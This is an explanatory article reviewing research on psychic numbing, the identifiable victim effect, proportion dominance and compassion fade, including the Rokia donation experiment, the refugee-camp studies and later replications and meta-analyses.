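# Psychic numbing and compassion fade: how concern changes as the number of victims grows

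## The identifiable victim effect and the question of larger numbers

Psychic numbing is the failure of feeling to keep pace with the number of people who suffer or die. Psychologists use this and several narrower terms for a group of findings about how concern for victims changes as their number grows. Much of the research comes from Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon and the institute Decision Research. He and his colleagues began with experiments on lifesaving programmes and charitable giving, and Slovic later proposed that numbing helps explain why the world so often fails to act to stop genocide. Some experiments suggest that each further victim adds a little less concern than the one before, and others suggest that the number makes hardly any difference. The strongest claim is that concern falls as the number grows, so that two children in danger move people less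 than one child does.

This research grew out of an older observation about single victims. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that the death of a particular person stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, and that most of the awe vanishes when the death is a statistical one. When the toddler Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. The thousands of children who die in car accidents every year attract no such response. Researchers use the term "identifiable victim effect" to mean that people are more willing to help a specific, identified person than unidentified or statistical victims, whom they know only as a number. In the 1990s the effect was still more a common belief than a tested result. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, remarked that nobody had yet listed or tested its possible causes.

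### The Rokia experiment

The best-known demonstration is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). An experimenter approached 159 people who were sitting alone on a university campus in Pennsylvania and paid each of them five one-dollar bills for filling in a survey about technology. Each person received the money with an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children.

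Some people received a letter with a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger or even starvation. The letter said their money would go to her. Others read only figures: food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi, three million hungry Zambians, four million Angolans driven from their homes, and more than 11 million Ethiopians in immediate need of food. The rest got both Rokia's story and the figures. Everyone then decided in private how many of the five dollars to put in the envelope.

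The letter about Rokia alone raised an average of $2.38, and the letter with only the figures raised $1.14. The letter that combined the two raised $1.43, significantly less than Rokia alone and not statistically different from the figures alone. A charity might have expected the combined letter to raise the most, since it contained every reason to give that the other letters did.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tested for the same effect and did not find it. They measured it with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in donations that a factor explains after accounting for other factors. Whether the victim was identified or statistical explained .000 (95% confidence interval .000 to .003), compared with .07 for the type of letter in the Rokia experiment. FORRT, an organisation that keeps an online atlas of replications,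 records the attempt as a failure.

Small and colleagues' participants gave away real dollar bills, whereas Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualisation, cites research suggesting that people treat real and hypothetical donations differently. The replication is therefore strong evidence against the effect in stated intentions, but weaker evidence against it in actual giving.

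Maier and colleagues think that scope insensitivity, which means responding in about the same way whatever the number of victims, describes the results better. It fits a null result of this kind, because people who offer as much for one girl as for millions are not favouring the girl. The result is still not reassuring about human judgement, since these people are also giving little weight to the additional victims.

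The wider literature also offers the effect little support. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons and found a correlation of .05 between identification and helping (confidence interval .003 to .10), a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation was .10 for a single identified victim and −.09 for an identified group, the latter not reliably different from zero. Studies that collected actual money averaged .08, a little above the rest, but the gap between real and intended giving was not statistically reliable.

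The true average correlation may be even lower than .05. Lee and Feeley found no serious sign of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. But Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with a different method, found moderate evidence of it, and estimated the average correlation at .002. One of the largest studies in the set, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of .004. The Rokia experiment had only about fifty people per letter and probably overstates any effect that exists.

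### Feeling and calculation

Small and colleagues explain their result by affect, which Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, defines as the sense, not necessarily conscious, that something is good or bad. Affect comes quickly and without effort in response to a photograph of a hungry girl, but not to a figure for maize production. Deliberate thought comes afterwards, and on this account it can dampen an existing feeling much more easily than it can create one. Getting people to think harder should therefore reduce donations to Rokia and leave donations to the statistical victims roughly unchanged.

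In one of two companion experiments, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that specific victims attract more help than statistics do. Without the lesson, Rokia, the specific victim, received $2.83 and the statistical victims $1.17. With it, Rokia received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. Giving became more consistent almost entirely because people gave less to Rokia. In the other experiment, 165 participants did a warm-up task before seeing the donation letter. Some solved arithmetic problems, such as how far an object moves in 360 seconds, and others wrote down what they felt on hearing words like "baby". The arithmetic group gave Rokia less than the feeling group did, but the warm-up made no difference to donations for the statistical victims.

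The evidence for affect itself is weaker than these results suggest. In the experiment with the lesson, Small and colleagues also asked people how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and how strongly they felt a moral duty to help. The answers did not differ significantly between people who saw Rokia and people who saw the statistics. But feelings correlated more strongly with donations among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (.55) than in the other groups (.33 to .39). Small and colleagues call this suggestive, which seems about right. The result is compatible with people relying more on their feelings when they see a single victim, but it does not show that seeing a single victim made them feel more.

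### What differs between one child and millions

Even if the gap between $2.38 and $1.14 is real, it would not show that larger numbers numb people, because the letters differed in several ways. One asked for help for Rokia, a single identified person, and the other for more than 21 million unidentified people. A donor who helps Rokia helps everyone her letter asks for, while five dollars for the food crisis reaches a tiny share of the people in need. Identification, number and share can each affect giving on its own.

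Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated a very weak form of identification. In their game, some players kept their money and others lost it, and the lucky players could give part of theirs to an unlucky one, whom they knew only by a number. They gave more when the recipient had already been drawn than when the draw was still to come. A field experiment for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families, had the same result. People contributed more when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected", although neither version told them anything about the family. In both experiments, the number of victims stayed the same, so the difference in giving cannot be a reaction to large numbers.

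The influence of share is harder to remove. Ten deaths seem catastrophic in a village of 200 but barely register in a country of many millions. The underlying habit, which psychologists call proportion dominance, is to judge a rescue more by the share of endangered people saved than by the number saved. Helping Rokia means helping one person out of one, the highest possible share. Jenni and Loewenstein's results pointed to proportion dominance as a cause of the identifiable victim effect. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* lists the two as separate findings. It calls proportion dominance a departure from sound judgement, on the grounds that the people a donor cannot help are no reason to withhold aid from those the donor can.

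Small and colleagues concede that the statistics may have hurt Rokia's appeal by making readers think of the huge number of victims, so that helping one girl seemed to make little difference. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because a page of arithmetic about moving objects, which gave no number of victims, also lowered gifts to Rokia.

To isolate the effect of number, an experimenter has to keep identification constant, for example by showing some people one named and photographed child and others two or more such children. The singularity effect is a stronger response to one identified victim than to a group of identified victims. Whether it exists matters far more to the question of larger numbers than anything in the Rokia letters.

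It also matters whether people see the options separately or together. In separate evaluation, each person judges one option alone, as did those who saw only Rokia or only the figures. In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options side by side. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, whose work Slovic describes, asked people to choose between donating to one sick child and donating to seven others, and 69% chose the seven. People evidently take the numbers into account when they can compare them. They have trouble doing so when they see one option alone, as they do in most appeals and news reports.

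### Four ways to value lives

Slovic presents the possibilities as four curves, each plotting the value of saving lives against the number of lives saved.

A straight line represents the view that every life has equal value, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. A curve that gets steeper represents the view that very large losses are disproportionately bad because they threaten the survival of a whole community. On this view, the last members of a people or species matter even more than those before them. Slovic treats both as accounts of how people *should* value lives.

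The other curves are meant to describe how people actually value lives. One rises steeply at first and then flattens. Saving a single life matters a great deal, but the difference between saving 87 lives and 88 is barely noticeable. Slovic takes this pattern, called diminishing sensitivity or psychophysical numbing, from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. A light four times as intense, for example, may look only twice as bright. The curve never turns down, so total concern never falls as the number of victims grows.

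The remaining curve is highest at one victim, starts to decline at two, and collapses at some larger number. Slovic proposed in 2007 that valuation "might" follow this curve, supported by a few small donation experiments. He needed an alternative to the flattening curve because that curve implies a strong initial response that persists as losses mount, and he did not see this in the world's reaction to genocide.

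If a donor would give $30 to save one child, the same donor might give more, the same amount, or less to save two.

| Gift for two children | Gift per child | What it amounts to | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $30 | Equal value for each life | 1 |
| $40 | $20 | Diminishing sensitivity | 0.42 |
| $30 | $15 | Scope insensitivity | 0 |
| $24 | $12 | Compassion fade | −0.32 |

The exponent comes from a formula of the kind psychophysicists use, V(N) = V(1) × N^β, where V(N) is the gift for N children and β measures how fast it grows. With β at 1, doubling the children doubles the gift. Between 0 and 1 the gift grows, but by less than the number of children. At 0 it stays put, and below 0 it shrinks. (Slovic gives no formula for his falling curve, so the last figure describes only the step from one child to two.)

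The gift per child falls in every row after the first. A finding that people give less per victim as the number of victims grows therefore does not, on its own, show compassion fade, or even scope insensitivity. Compassion fade requires the total donation to fall. A cap on donations can also make people look insensitive to number. Someone who would give all five dollars for Rokia cannot give more for two children, however much more they care.

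### How the terms shifted

The vocabulary makes these distinctions needlessly hard to keep. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced the term "psychic numbing" in the 1960s to describe a reaction he had found among survivors of the Hiroshima bombing, who told him that they had very quickly "ceased to feel". The numbness was protective, and it let rescue workers keep working among the dead and injured. It was a response to overwhelming horror at close range, which is very different from a reader's indifference to a casualty figure in a newspaper.

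In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) coined "psychophysical numbing" for their finding about rescues in larger and smaller disasters. They explained in a footnote that they meant a more cognitive or perceptual insensitivity than Lifton's numbing, which was emotional and helped people cope. Psychophysical numbing might lead people to misjudge the consequences of their actions.

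Ten years later Slovic applied Lifton's term, psychic numbing, to the curve that peaks and falls, which he also called "the collapse of compassion". He noted that, unlike the numbing at Hiroshima, this kind benefits no one. His *Valuing life* (2024) instead uses "psychic numbing" for the flattening curve, and "compassion fade" and "compassion collapse" for the decline. The term has thus meant a survivor's defence against horror, a fall in concern, and concern that grows too slowly. It works best as a general name for feeling that fails to keep up with the number of victims, with "psychophysical numbing" used for the flattening curve and "compassion fade" only for a fall in total concern.

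## Why saving the same number of lives can seem worth less in a larger disaster

Psychophysical numbing takes its name from nineteenth-century research on the senses. E. H. Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it reaches a fixed percentage of what was already there. Someone who can just feel 2 grams added to a 100-gram weight will need about 20 grams added to a kilogram. Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fitted the measurements better:

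ψ = kφ^β

Here φ is the physical magnitude, ψ is the strength of the sensation, and k only sets the units. For brightness, loudness and the value of money, β is usually below 1, so the curve flattens.

People can perceive death tolls in the same way. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged the size of wars with an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (They write "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) But when the experimenters gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, almost a straight line. The flattening therefore cannot come from a fixed limit on what people can take in.

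### From death tolls to rescues

On this account, the value of a rescue is the drop in perceived loss. If the exponent is 0.5, perceived loss is the square root of the number of deaths. When 11,000 people are going to die, the perceived loss is about 104.9 units. Saving 4,500 of them leaves 6,500 deaths, or about 80.6 units, a drop of about 24. When 250,000 people are going to die, the same rescue reduces the perceived loss from 500 units to about 495.5, a drop of about 4.5. Saving the 4,500 lives therefore seems worth more than five times as much in the smaller disaster.

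Diminishing sensitivity makes the size of a disaster affect the value of a rescue only if people see the rescue as reducing a loss. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of decisions under uncertainty, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and the value function flattens as the gain or loss grows. In the calculation above, the reference point is a world in which nobody dies, so the rescue undoes a small part of a very large loss. But someone could instead start from a world in which everyone in danger dies and count each survivor as a gain. The rescue is then worth the square root of 4,500, about 67 units, however many other people are in danger.

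People could also reach the same preference by comparing percentages, without any such curve. The rescue saves 41% of the people in the smaller disaster and 1.8% in the larger one. This is called proportion dominance, and Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues treat it as part of psychophysical numbing. The two ideas overlap mathematically because, under Fechner's logarithmic law, the drop in perceived loss depends only on the share of expected deaths that a rescue prevents. They differ when part of the problem has already been solved, as in one of the experiments below.

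### Refugee camps and water planes

In the summer of 1994, cholera was killing Rwandan refugees in camps in Zaire. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students on an economics statistics course to imagine being an official in a small developing country and to consider four programmes. One would improve roads and another would reduce unemployment. The other two would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000.

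The students rated their preference between pairs of programmes, on a scale running to 6 in each direction, but never compared the two water programmes with each other. Against the same domestic alternatives, ratings averaged 0.45 in favour of the small-camp programme and 0.20 against the large-camp programme. The researchers then asked directly where it was better to save lives. About 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% the larger one, and 42% had no preference, although nearly all the students had just confirmed that both programmes would save the same number.

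There are sensible reasons to prefer the small camp. Handing out scarce water among 250,000 desperate people might start a riot, and survivors in a crowded camp might catch cholera again. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues checked the students' written explanations for both concerns. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, but several of them used it to argue for the larger camp. This evidence is helpful but not conclusive, because people do not always write down their reasons.

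In another experiment, 162 students judged whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to various camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day wherever it went. Each student rated eight scenarios, which varied the size of the camp, how much of its need for clean water other donors were already meeting, and whether the plane's equipment was certain to work or had a 60% chance of working. The researchers excluded the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp, because that belief gave them a good reason to favor small camps.

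On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit of sending a plane at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it 93% of the time to small camps and 59% of the time to large ones. Reliability affected the ratings much less. Equipment with a 60% chance of working saves an average of 900 people instead of 1,500, yet it lowered the benefit rating only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size had no effect on the number saved, but it changed the ratings more than five times as much as the expected loss of 600 lives did.

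These results also count against the riot and contagion explanations. Both dangers should be greatest in a large camp with hardly any clean water, and much smaller in a large camp where 93% of victims already have it. The students rated both kinds of large camp lower by about the same amount.

### Testing the curve against a percentage rule

The water-plane experiment can also distinguish the curve from a simple percentage rule, because some camps had already received help. The 1,500 people the plane would help made up 45% of the disease victims in a small camp and 2% in a large one, so the camps had about 3,300 and 75,000 victims, respectively. The table applies the square-root curve to the victims still without water.

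| Camp size | Need met, before and after | Victims without water, before and after | Drop in perceived loss | Share of all victims helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 5% to 50% | 3,167 to 1,667 | 15.4 | 45% |
| 11,000 | 50% to 95% | 1,667 to 167 | 27.9 | 45% |
| 250,000 | 5% to 7% | 71,250 to 69,750 | 2.8 | 2% |
| 250,000 | 93% to 95% | 5,250 to 3,750 | 11.2 | 2% |

If the students were following the curve, earlier aid should have mattered a lot, because bringing a crisis close to its end puts the remaining need on the steep part of the curve, where each life counts for more. Averaged over the four rows, earlier aid should have had about 70% as much influence as camp size, and exponents from 0.3 to 0.9 give nearly the same figure. It actually had about 24% as much. The students rated the plane at 5.73 where other donors had already met much of the need and 5.27 where they had not. Earlier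 aid made no significant difference to whether they chose to send the plane (77% against 75%).

A rule based on the share of all victims helped fits the results better. It predicts a large effect of camp size and no effect of earlier aid, which is close to what happened. It doesn't explain the small effect that earlier aid had on the ratings, but some students may have liked completing what earlier aid had begun.

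Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found no interaction, so earlier aid had a similar effect in small and large camps. This is weaker evidence against the curve than it might seem, because the curve implies a gain from earlier aid of 12.5 units in small camps and 8.4 in large ones, a difference that could easily go undetected on a nine-point scale. The small overall effect of earlier aid is a better reason to doubt the curve, though this reasoning depends on ratings rising roughly in proportion to perceived value.

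The design also made a percentage rule easy to follow. Every page gave the percentage of need that the camp was meeting and the percentage it would meet with the plane, but students would have had to work out the number of disease victims themselves.

### The $10 million grant

The curve fits the results of the third experiment better. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation that funds medical treatments. Three institutions each wanted $10 million, for diseases that had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the past year. The students stated the minimum number of lives each treatment would have to save to deserve the money.

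About 65% set a higher minimum for the more common diseases. Their median minimum rose from 9,000 lives for the rarest disease to 60,000 for the next and 100,000 for the most common. By Slovic's calculation, the implied value of a life fell from $1,111 to $100. Another 28% gave the same minimum for every disease, and they were willing to spend far more per life. Their median minimum was only 100 lives, or $100,000 each.

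A strict percentage rule does not fit the median answers of the 65%. They wanted the treatment to save 60% of the people who would die from the rarest disease, but only 38% and 34% for the other two. At a constant 60%, they would have asked for 96,000 and 174,000 lives. A curve with an exponent of 0.25 fits closely. If saving 9,000 of 15,000 people is just good enough, the curve implies minimums of about 61,000 and 98,000 for the other two diseases.

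This curve may describe the group without describing how any individual in it thinks. Sixteen students kept the percentage constant. Another 91 lowered it as the disease became more common, though many of them changed it by no more than five percentage points. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggest that these students picked a reasonable percentage for the least common disease and then adjusted it slightly for the others. Some may also have thought that a treatment with more potential patients should save more of them for the same price, which would not be psychic numbing.

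The preference for smaller diseases mostly disappeared when the same students ranked the treatments. They were now told that the treatments would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000, and 20,000 of 290,000. Under both the curve and the percentage rule, the first treatment should rank highest and the last lowest. Only 26 of the 164 students who answered chose that order. Ninety-nine chose the reverse, ranking the treatments by lives saved, and the other 39 gave mixed orders.

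The ranking task placed the treatments side by side and stated how many deaths each would prevent, whereas the earlier task gave each disease a separate page and stated only how many people it killed. Either change could have helped, and the experiment does not show which did. In any case, most of these students did not firmly believe that a life is worth less when more people are dying.

### Why a percentage is persuasive

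A percentage is easy to judge because it has a known maximum. In an airport-safety study by Slovic and three colleagues, some students read about equipment expected to save 150 lives, and others read that it would save 98% of 150 lives at risk. The second group supported the equipment more strongly, although it would save three fewer people. Support was lower at 95%, 90% and 85%, but even saving 85%, or about 128 lives, received more support than saving 150.

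Slovic's explanation is that saving 150 lives seems good in a vague way, whereas saving 98% is clearly almost perfect. The curve cannot easily explain the result, since nobody told the students that the 150 lives belonged to a larger disaster. Students who read only "150 lives" had to guess how many people were at risk, which weakens the comparison. Some may have imagined thousands and concluded that the equipment did not work very well.

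Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) removed that ambiguity in *Scope insensitivity* by asking students in Vienna to choose between a project that would feed 102 of 115 starving people and one that would feed 105 of 247. Two thirds of the 36 who answered chose to feed the 102. Earlier in the session, most of the students had said that aid should rise in a straight line with the number of people in need. Three extra lives are easier to overlook than the 10,000 at stake in the grant ranking, which may be why comparing the projects side by side did not lead most students to choose the one that fed more people.

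Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that people often confuse the number of lives saved with the proportion saved. In *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (1997), he found that people would pay less for government medical insurance when a disease had more incurable patients, even though the number it would cure stayed the same. In a second experiment, he described reductions in risk either as a percentage or as a number of lives saved. The description did not affect how participants valued the reductions, although it should have, because they knew that some of the diseases were more common than others.

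The same kind of confusion appears where no lives are at stake. Baron's *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997) describes a survey in which New Zealanders rated public services either by their total value or by their value per dollar. Both sets of ratings correlated equally with the services' cost (.55), as if people had answered a single question about how important each service was. When asked how much good the plane would do, the students who favoured small camps may similarly have judged how much of the problem it would solve, so their answers do not necessarily show that they felt less for people in large camps.

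But confusion cannot fully explain the preference for saving a higher percentage. Dickert and colleagues report that people who have this preference tend to keep it after someone points out that it means saving fewer lives. They also note that the preference can be reasonable. If the aim is to preserve a threatened community, saving most of a small group may achieve it, while saving a few people from a large group may not. This defence applies better to a village or an endangered people than to victims of a disease who have nothing else in common.

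### Where the curve might come from

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara offer a different explanation of diminishing sensitivity, described in the British Academy Review (2010). They think people have no built-in scale for death tolls and instead judge the size of a disaster by how it ranks among others they remember.

Suppose someone remembers ten disasters, with 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 20, 60, 400 and 9,000 deaths. A disaster that kills 10 people is worse than five of these. With 20 more deaths, it would be worse than seven. A disaster that kills 1,000 is worse than nine, and 20 more deaths would not change its rank. Small disasters are much more common than large ones, so for most people, a disaster's rank among those they remember will rise quickly at low death tolls and more slowly at high ones.

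The theory implies that the curve differs between places. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in India and Indonesia, where disasters that kill very many people are more common, and in Japan and the United States, where they are rarer. Sensitivity fell off more sharply in Japan and the United States. These countries differ in many other ways, but the researchers also changed people's choices about risks to life by first showing them different death tolls. That makes it much more likely that experience has some effect.

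Their account explains why the exponent might vary between groups or tasks. It explains the water-plane results no better than a fixed curve does. Rank also changes faster at low death tolls, so their account also predicts that earlier aid would matter a great deal.

### A mixed replication

In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated both refugee experiments with 4,799 people in five online samples from the United States and Britain. The water-plane result replicated in both attempts. The effect of camp size had a partial eta squared of .62 in one and .24 in the other, compared with .55 in the original.

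In all three attempts to replicate the paired-programme experiment, people preferred the water programme for the larger camp, the reverse of the original result. The effects were .06, .21 and .13. The original effect was .14 in favour of the smaller camp, but with only 54 students its 90% confidence interval ran from .02 to .28. Ziano and colleagues call the reversed preference "psychophysical sensitization". It is a more serious problem for the curve than a null result would have been, because the curve implies that people should prefer the small-camp programme in both experiments.

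One likely reason for the difference is that the water-plane pages gave people percentages. In the paired-programme experiment, participants had to calculate the percentage from the size of the camp and the number of people the water would save. Those who did not do this may have taken a camp of 250,000 as a sign of a more serious emergency.

The two experiments also gave people different alternatives. In the water-plane experiment, people decided whether to help each camp. In the paired-programme experiment, they weighed helping refugees abroad against funding roads and jobs in a country they were asked to imagine as their own. A larger emergency may have seemed a better reason to send money abroad. Ziano and colleagues list a preference for one's own country among the possible influences, along with political ideology, knowledge, and the way people compare the programmes.

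None of this explains why the students in 1994 preferred the smaller camp. They had heard about the Rwandan refugees in the news that summer, which may have changed how they thought about the camps, but a chance result in a small sample is at least as plausible. FORRT's atlas lists no other replication of the experiments by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, and records this one as mixed. Researchers could test directly whether the percentages cause the effect by removing them from the water-plane pages or adding them to the paired programmes. There is fairly good evidence that people favour a rescue when they can see that it saves a large share of the victims, but much weaker evidence that a larger disaster by itself makes each life seem less valuable.

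## Whether caring declines from one victim to two or more

The most direct test of compassion fade is whether a group of identified victims attracts less money in total than one identified victim does.

### One sick child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, ran this test with real money. The participants were 153 students in Jerusalem who had each just earned 20 shekels in another experiment. They read about either one child or eight children who would die unless donors raised money for a new drug. The target was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both versions, and the drug would save all eight children or none, so the share of victims helped did not differ. Some students also saw names, ages and a photograph. The single child's photograph came from the group portrait of the eight.

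Students who saw these details gave an average of 10.71 shekels to the single child and 5.03 to the eight. Much of the gap came from refusals, since 42% gave nothing to the group, compared with only 10% for the single child. Without the details, the single child received an average of 6.59 shekels and the eight received 8.17, but this difference is not reliable.

Larger numbers alone therefore did not reduce giving. Kogut and Ritov argue that people form a vivid, coherent impression of one person but not of a group, so a name and a face add feeling only when there is one victim. This explains the extra money the single child received, but not why names and faces reduced gifts to the group from 8.17 shekels to 5.03, a result they had not expected.

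The common target creates another difficulty, because eight families sharing a bill of 1.5 million shekels each need less help from strangers than one family facing it alone. Kogut and Ritov asked another 67 students about hypothetical gifts, with a target eight times as high for the group. They still said they would give more to the single child, 38.62 shekels against 27.85, though the gap was proportionally smaller.

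The effect may also depend on need. When gifted toddlers from poor families needed money for a special study programme, students offered 79.58 shekels for one identified child and 33.04 for an identified group. When nothing suggested that the families were poor, the offers were 26.58 and 18.70. This pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059).

### A replication with 1,835 people

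A companion paper, *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), reported three more experiments with the sick children. In one, 78 students gave real money, averaging 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight. In another, 112 students said what they would give. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated this hypothetical-gift experiment. The researchers recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after preregistered exclusions. About half saw one of the four original versions.

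| Average hypothetical gift | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with names and photographs | 52.9 shekels | 29.9 shekels |
| Original, without them | 36.1 shekels | 45.4 shekels |
| Replication, with names and photographs | $2.75 | $2.72 |
| Replication, without them | $2.85 | $2.70 |

The interaction between number and identification had a partial eta squared of .062 (90% confidence interval .01 to .15) in the original study and .00 in the replication. FORRT records the replication as a failure and lists no other replication of the companion paper.

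The remaining participants learned that the children were either American or Russian. Kogut and Ritov had suspected that the singularity effect occurs only for victims from the donor's own group. But the gap between offers for one child and for eight was smaller when the children were American (14 cents) than when they were Russian (36 cents), although this difference was not reliable. Across all versions, people offered an average of $2.78 for one child and $2.61 for eight (p = .067). If compassion fade exists in stated intentions of this kind, it is probably small.

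Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that their measure was limited because participants imagined having $5 and could offer no more, whereas the original question was open-ended. About 36% of those who saw identified American children offered the full amount. But the cap is unlikely to hide an effect as large as the original one, because average offers were only a little over half the maximum, which left plenty of room for the group to receive less.

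### From one child to two

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, went further than Kogut and Ritov and proposed that concern can begin to fall with the second victim. They adapted the letter about Rokia by adding a nine-year-old boy, Moussa. Swedish students read about one of the children or both, and every version included names, photographs and stories. The table shows average gifts in kronor for these experiments and two later ones, described below.

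| Participants | Gift | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 students | Hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| 168 students | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| 107 students, who each saw all three group sizes | Real | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 131 students, unrelated children | Hypothetical | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Same 131 students, children from one family | Hypothetical | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

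Donations were 30% lower for two children than for one when the money was hypothetical, and 12% lower when it was real. These differences were about 0.86 and 0.26 standard deviations, respectively. The real-money result (t = 1.67) is significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that two children might receive more than one. A two-tailed test gives a p-value of about .10. This is weak support for the most important claim here, that people actually give less money to two children than to one.

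The experiment with 107 students provides better evidence of a decline. Each student saw eight appeals for a single child, eight for pairs and eight for groups of eight, and the order of these three blocks varied. Students had 70 kronor to give from in each block, and the researchers collected the donation from one randomly chosen decision. Giving fell steadily as the groups grew (p < .001), but the average was only 14% lower for eight children than for one.

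### Which feeling declines

Västfjäll and colleagues also recorded activity in the cheek muscles used in smiling and the brow muscles used in frowning. Smiling-muscle activity was highest for a single child (0.41 on a standardised scale) and much lower for two (0.12) and eight (0.09). Frowning-muscle activity showed no reliable trend. The correlation between smiling-muscle activity and donations was also strongest for one child, at .44, compared with .16 for eight.

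They interpret the smiling activity as a sign of compassion or of the pleasure people expect from helping, but the recording cannot distinguish between the two. It did measure the reaction while people looked at the children. In the real-money experiment with Rokia and Moussa, students rated how they felt about donating only after they had decided. Giving generously may itself have made them feel better about donating, so the link between these ratings and donations does not show which caused the other.

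The studies' results also differ on which feelings matter, though each fits the general idea that feelings drive the singularity effect. In Kogut and Ritov's companion paper, a single identified child made people more worried, upset and sad, and those feelings predicted giving, but ratings of sympathy and compassion did not. In their experiment with gifted children, sympathy did predict giving. Västfjäll and colleagues found that positive feeling declined but negative feeling did not.

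### Describing the children as a family

If people respond less to a group because they cannot picture it as a unit, presenting the victims as a unit should increase their response. Smith, Faro and Burson had already found, in *More for the many*, that people gave more to six children when the children were siblings, and more to endangered animals when the animals were shown moving in unison.

Västfjäll and colleagues tested this with 131 students, about 26 for each version. Eight unrelated children attracted 20.0 kronor, while a family of eight attracted 32.1, about as much as a single child. The difference between the two groups of eight is statistically significant, but the smaller difference between two unrelated children and two siblings (25.9 against 32.9) is again significant only on a one-tailed test.

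The paper also reports a significant linear decline across one, two and eight unrelated children. However, the statistic it gives has four degrees of freedom, so it compares all five versions, including the families. It shows that the versions differed somewhere but does not isolate the decline.

The family versions changed the photographs as well as the description. Unrelated children appeared in separate photographs, and siblings appeared together in one. Kogut and Ritov's results suggest that the shared photograph didn't make the difference, because their eight children also appeared in a group portrait and still received less than one child. Being related probably matters more, and there may be a good reason for that, since eight hungry children in one household put more strain on their parents than eight children in separate homes. The students rated the family of eight as needing more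 help than the unrelated eight (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale).

Describing the children as a family only partly remedies compassion fade. It brought the total for eight siblings back up to the level for one child, so each sibling would receive about 4 kronor, while a single child would receive 32. Giving the same total for eight children as for one is scope insensitivity, and it is still far from valuing the children equally.

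### A gamble with named engineers

Västfjäll and colleagues also looked for compassion fade in decisions about deaths. They asked 559 students in Oregon to imagine a train leaking poisonous gas and to choose between two plans. Plan A had an equal chance of 40 or 60 deaths, and Plan B had an equal chance of 150 deaths or none. Plan A had fewer expected deaths, 50 against 75, but about half the students chose Plan B.

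In other versions, the better outcome of Plan B was the death of one, two or three chemical engineers, whose names and pictures the students saw. The share choosing Plan B dropped to 34% with one engineer, and was 33% with two and 40% with three. The initial drop is statistically reliable, but the rise from two engineers to three is not. Students who chose Plan B preferred it more strongly with two engineers than with one, which is the main sign of fading concern in this experiment.

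Even the initial drop is hard to interpret. Many students who chose Plan B in the original version said they liked the chance that no one would die, and any death would remove that appeal. To show that the engineer's identity mattered, the experiment would have needed a version in which one unnamed person died.

### The wider record

A meta-analysis gives compassion fade more support than any of these experiments does alone. *Helping one or helping many* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) combined 95 samples from 41 studies, with 13,259 participants. People said they would give less help to larger groups of victims, and they gave less. They also expected helping a larger group to feel less good and to make less difference, but their empathic concern was not significantly lower. People may therefore help a group less because doing so seems less rewarding or less effective, even when they sympathise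 just as much.

Västfjäll and colleagues had measured something similar to this sense of making a difference. In their experiment with hypothetical donations, students thought a gift was less likely to help two children than one, but this belief did not account for the lower donations. Perceived impact plays a larger role in the pooled evidence.

Butts and colleagues also examined whether the effect depends on the total number of victims in a disaster, how certain and severe the threat is, and whether the suffering is likely to continue. One objection to compassion fade is that people give huge sums after natural disasters, such as the more than $4 billion donated after Hurricane Katrina. Västfjäll and colleagues reply that such disasters are sudden and heavily reported, unlike chronic hunger. But the literature review *Epidemiology of compassion* reports that Butts and colleagues found no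 significant association between how chronic suffering is and helping, which gives little support to the part of the reply about suddenness.

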